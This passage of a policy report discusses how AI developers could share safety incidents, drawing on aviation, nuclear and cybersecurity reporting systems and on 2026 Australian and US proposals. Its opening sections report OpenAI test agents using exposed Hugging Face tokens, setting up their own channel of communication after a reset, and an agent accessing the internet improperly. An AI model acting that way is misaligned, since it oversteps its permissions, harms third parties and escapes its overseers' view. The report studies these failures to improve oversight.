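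It is unclear whether Irregular or any of the developers warned the others before July. OpenAI's July statement and its updates mention contact with Hugging Face, with a software vendor and with the owners of affected services, but no private warning to rival developers. A company could have sent a confidential warning, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, without mentioning it in a public statement.

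A warning might also have helped Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face customers, and on the 26th they used some of these tokens to create material on Hugging Face's website. If OpenAI had noticed and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have looked for other exposed tokens and cancelled them. This might only have slowed the July attackers, who combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack.

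OpenAI probably had the best opportunity to prevent the attack, in early July. The company installed a fresh copy of the compromised service, which erased the agents' messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day new agents had found another way to communicate. Repairing the known flaws was therefore not enough, but a longer pause in the tests would have prevented this attack. OpenAI conceded in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

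A warning about closed test environments would have helped Medicare less. The agent in that incident was researching public spending and probably had permission to use the internet. OpenAI needed to notice what the agent did online, which required monitoring such work as it happened. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model accesses the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

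### The official inquiries

On 31 July, a group of watchdog organisations asked the US Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Australia acted faster than Congress, where Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats were still only planning their oversight in November.

An Australian parliamentary committee wrote to Anthony Albanese on 12 October, six days after hearing from OpenAI. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them.

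A separate "rapid review" by government agencies produced 18 recommendations, which the government accepted in full on 10 November. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents involved in cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review did not itself create a duty to report or set a starting date. OpenAI had already told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting.

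Another recommendation concerns a possible crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful activity and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. It could encourage better monitoring, but it could also make companies reluctant to admit what their monitoring had missed.

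The Australian government expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary. National standards due by the end of 2026 would also specify how companies should notify the government. A named office with someone on duty would have prevented part of the Medicare delay, because OpenAI's email first sat unread in a public inbox. The summary also says the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

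The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public could not see what officials thought had gone wrong. Two weeks later, it released the emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, which revealed some of what had happened. The messages documented the delays at OpenAI and in Canberra, and showed that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

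## What do aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity show?

Airlines, nuclear operators and computer-security teams have long needed to warn one another about failures they would rather not admit. Each industry gives people a different reason to report. Pilots gain protection from punishment, the heads of nuclear companies face pressure from one another, and security teams receive other companies' warnings. AI developers could borrow from all three, but there are only a few of them and they compete intensely. Many flaws in their systems also lack a complete fix, and reporting a flaw can help an attacker.

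### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's instructions and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

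The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Many pilots didn't want to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which studies aviation but can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

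A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude, for example, can write to NASA describing what happened, with a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may call with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the pilot, and remove anything else that could identify the people involved. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA puts many of the edited reports in a public database. It says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who sent a report.

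The pilot keeps the strip as proof of the report. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation in the past five years. The FAA also can't use the report as evidence. These protections don't cover people who report accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names included.

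NASA has received about two million aviation safety reports since 1976, and in recent years about 100,000 a year. The reports are useful for discovering problems but poor for measuring how common they are, because pilots have more reason to file a report if they think a controller noticed their mistake.

Since 2007 airlines have also pooled recordings from flight computers and reports from their crews through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, combines the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't see individual rivals' figures, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone. By 2021 the programme included about 40 airlines, which accounted for nearly all American airline flights.

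The effect of this pooling is hard to isolate. The FAA estimates that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but most of that decade had passed before the programme began. Better cockpit warnings and training also made flying safer.

Organizations can also fail to use the data they have. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in about three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other there. The FAA had access to such records but had not moved the helicopter route.

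Sending reports to a body other than the regulator is probably the easiest part of the aviation system for AI to copy. Australia plans to make frontier developers report incidents quickly and to create a regulator that can penalise them. The government has accepted a recommendation to explore protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. But the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's announcement did not say whether officials could use a company's own report against it. Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply expertise and leave penalties to the regulator, so it could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation.

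The ten days that pilots have to file a report would be too long for AI. Suppose one of the OpenAI staff who let the suspicious test continue on 27 June 2026 had disagreed and taken the full ten days to report it, on 7 July. NASA aims to read reports within three working days, so this one might not have been read until 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. A regulator's promise not to penalise the employee would not have been enough either, because they would have worried more about being fired than about a government penalty.

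Removing names from reports also works less well for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only a few companies run large tests with AI agents, so people in the industry could often guess which one a report described. Publishing a description of a confusing chart doesn't make flying more dangerous, but attackers could use a public database of jailbreaks. A reporting system for AI could publish accounts of accidents and withhold jailbreaks that work.

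### Nuclear power

The American nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 those operators faced a similar fault and made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

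A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Before the end of that year, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch the operators work, interview staff and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

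The reports are confidential, but chief executives see one another's ratings at a private annual meeting. A poor rating therefore embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion may matter most. It also raises the company's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account. American law gives companies another reason to care about safety at one another's plants. After a serious accident at any plant, every operator may have to contribute more than $150 million for each of its own reactors.

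INPO also collects reports of failures, works out their causes and tells every plant what to change. The next visiting team checks whether the plant has made the change. Few other warning systems include such a check, and it might have helped at Three Mile Island, where the problem was that nobody had made sure the operators had learned the relevant lesson.

This pressure has the backing of a regulator that can close plants. Peer pressure alone was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe assessment, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

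Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one per reactor a year by the 2000s. INPO probably contributed, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

Critics object that people who live near a nuclear plant can't see its rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) or tell whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that fund it. In 1984 a consumer group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. The commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1992, partly because companies might stop volunteering information that the government would release. The public can still read the commission's own inspection reports. If AI companies adopted INPO's secrecy without a similar public inspector, outsiders would know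 much less about them than about nuclear plants.

Like frontier AI, the nuclear industry has few companies, and an accident at one could hurt them all. INPO's method also suits flaws that have no complete fix, because visitors can judge how a company supervises its tests and responds to alarms. At OpenAI, a review team could have asked why leaders hadn't heard from responders about the agents' message board.

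Rivalry is a bigger obstacle. In 1979 most electricity companies served separate regions, so engineers visiting another company were not trying to take its customers. INPO survived when some electricity markets later opened to competition, but a reviewer from a rival AI developer might see how a company is building its next product. Permanent staff who agreed not to join a competitor for a year or two after leaving could do the reviews instead. Developers also have no shared insurer that charges more for a bad rating. Without such an insurer or a regulator, a company could ignore the reviewers.

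### Cybersecurity

In 1998 President Clinton asked the industries that run essential services to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Banks founded one of the earliest in 1999. Members usually pay a fee. When a member reports an attack, the centre's analysts can remove the member's name, add information from other members, and send out a warning.

People who send a warning need to be able to limit how widely it is shared. To do this, many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government agency devised in the early 2000s and an international association of security teams now maintains. The table shows the current version and how a developer might use it to mark what it knows about the biological step.

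| Mark | Who may see it | Possible use for the biological step |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | A jailbreak that still defeats the filter |
| Amber, strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The step and the test questions |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Signs of misuse that business customers should watch for |
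| Green | The wider community of defenders, but not the public | The kind of laboratory work to test for |
| Clear | Anyone | The risk was high before safeguards and low after them |

The marks are quick to apply and easy to understand, but they have no legal force of their own, so the sender has to trust the recipient or rely on a contract. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, they also don't limit what a recipient may do with the information.

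Many members of such systems receive much more than they contribute. The clearest figures come from the US Department of Homeland Security's automated exchange, which isn't an ISAC but also relies on voluntary contributions. In mid-2018 about 190 companies and other outside organisations were receiving its warnings, but only six were sending any. According to the department's inspector general, the number of threat indicators that participants shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing.

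A member that only receives information is not always a problem. A small hospital may have nothing to report, and a warning that protects it leaves attackers with one fewer target. But each frontier developer knows things about its own models that others cannot easily discover, so if one of six shares nothing, the others may miss much of what there is to learn.

Of the three fields, cybersecurity is the most like AI in the danger that attackers will read a warning. But its information exchanges work best when the recipient can act at once, for example by blocking an internet address. A jailbreak may still work if it is reworded, so an AI exchange would need to keep following up on each warning after the first fix is ready.

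### Three proposals for AI

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told three government bodies to set up an ISAC for AI (Cybersecurity Dive). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) proposes a centre with a wider membership and clearer rules. The table compares both with the Standards Authority that the three largest American developers are planning, as described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

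| | Federal AI-ISAC | Gekker and colleagues' centre | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would run it** | Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Cyber Director would set it up; nobody has named an operator | A dedicated professional body, led by industry, government or both | A body that the three companies create; its leaders are undecided |
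| **Who could join** | Undecided | AI developers, large companies that use AI, and government agencies | Undecided, but aimed at developers of the most advanced models |
| **What they would share** | Intelligence about threats to AI security | Incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities, threats and lessons for defence | Incident reports in a standard form; the recipients are undecided |
| **Why firms would contribute** | No incentive announced | Benefits tied to reporting, fees, and legal protection | No enforcement powers announced |

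**The federal AI-ISAC** does not appear to have launched yet. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said that discussions were continuing and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). An apparently separate group took the same name in October 2025 (AI-ISAC, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025), so a company looking for the federal centre could easily find the wrong one.

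Some people in the field doubt that AI needs its own centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues that the government should use the centres it has. This makes sense for AI-assisted attacks on a bank, which already reports attacks to the financial centre and would only lose time by reporting twice. But most members of existing centres defend computer networks and couldn't test whether a model helps with a pathogen, so the argument is weaker for the biological step.

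The US government has built other channels. CISA (2025) published voluntary procedures for sharing incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, began in 2026 under the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. It reports confirmed flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The White House's cyber director said in The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* that developers of open models also take part.

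These channels give companies uneven protection. In July 2026 CISA set up a new group of councils for critical infrastructure (Edwards 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Their charter omits the liability protection that participants had under an earlier council, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said companies had relied on that protection to speak candidly. The 2015 law that protects the sharing of information about cyber threats was also due to expire in December, according to CNA's 12 November report, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

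At that meeting, the White House's Super Intelligence Force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. But CISA, which has the most experience running such exchanges, had no visible role in the force when it began, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The force may therefore write its information-sharing rules without the people who know why earlier exchanges struggled.

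For **The field-wide agenda**, Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research and held a workshop to rank possible work on AI security. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The rankings show what a small group of well-placed people want, but are weaker evidence that a new information-sharing centre would work. Gekker and colleagues call information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) effective in finance, energy and healthcare, but they don't measure the effect.

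The centre proposed by Gekker and colleagues would cover near misses and failures specific to AI as well as attacks. Its rules would separate safety information from product plans, limit access by tier, and restrict how members use what they receive. They also want strong security for the centre itself, because a break-in would expose every member's weaknesses. They favour speed over completeness, because a flaw found today may be irrelevant within months.

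To prevent free-riding, they suggest membership fees, expected contributions, and incident reports as a condition of receiving benefits. A fee would pay the staff but wouldn't make members report incidents. A company could fill a quota with old jailbreaks and withhold its embarrassing failures. A better check, drawing on INPO's practice, might be for the centre's staff to visit each member once a year and compare its internal incident log with what it reported to the centre.

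The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. Gekker and colleagues' rule would avoid this problem only if members reported to the centre and the centre did not automatically pass the reports to a regulator. Confidential inspections of a company's logs would also need legal protection, or its lawyers might advise the company to write less down.

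Three of the agenda's writers work for Irregular, which tests AI models for developers, and two of them founded it. They disclosed that the company could profit from several recommendations, such as those on audits, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. Irregular would gain less directly from a sharing centre, so the conflict is only a minor reason to doubt this part of the agenda.

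**The Standards Authority for Frontier AI** grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He wanted an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

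They first wanted the federal government to oversee the body. According to 李, a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new controls, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The body would set rules for incident reports, support outside testing before release, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would also test models, as the Commerce Department's testing centre already does.

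The candidates to lead the new body included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, though the planners had not approached everyone on their list. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a possible scientific adviser. METR reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI and might need the new body's certification, so Barnes would have to stay out of the decision on whether to certify it.

The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerages. The law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join it. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees its rules. A voluntary AI body would have none of this power, and a member could leave if it disliked a reporting rule. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had a different objection, accusing the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A government overseer could address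 both problems by making the rules binding and letting smaller companies appeal against them.

In October, Daws reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) that Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation. Permission would give the organisation some official standing but would not oblige anyone to join. The three companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

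The White House accord may give the new body some influence sooner. On 3 December the signatories, including Meta, agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If companies hired only auditors certified by the new body, the body could require those auditors to check that each company had reported its incidents. These checks would cover Meta even if the body left Meta's models out of its first assessments. But a company could choose an uncertified auditor unless the government or its customers insisted on a certified one.
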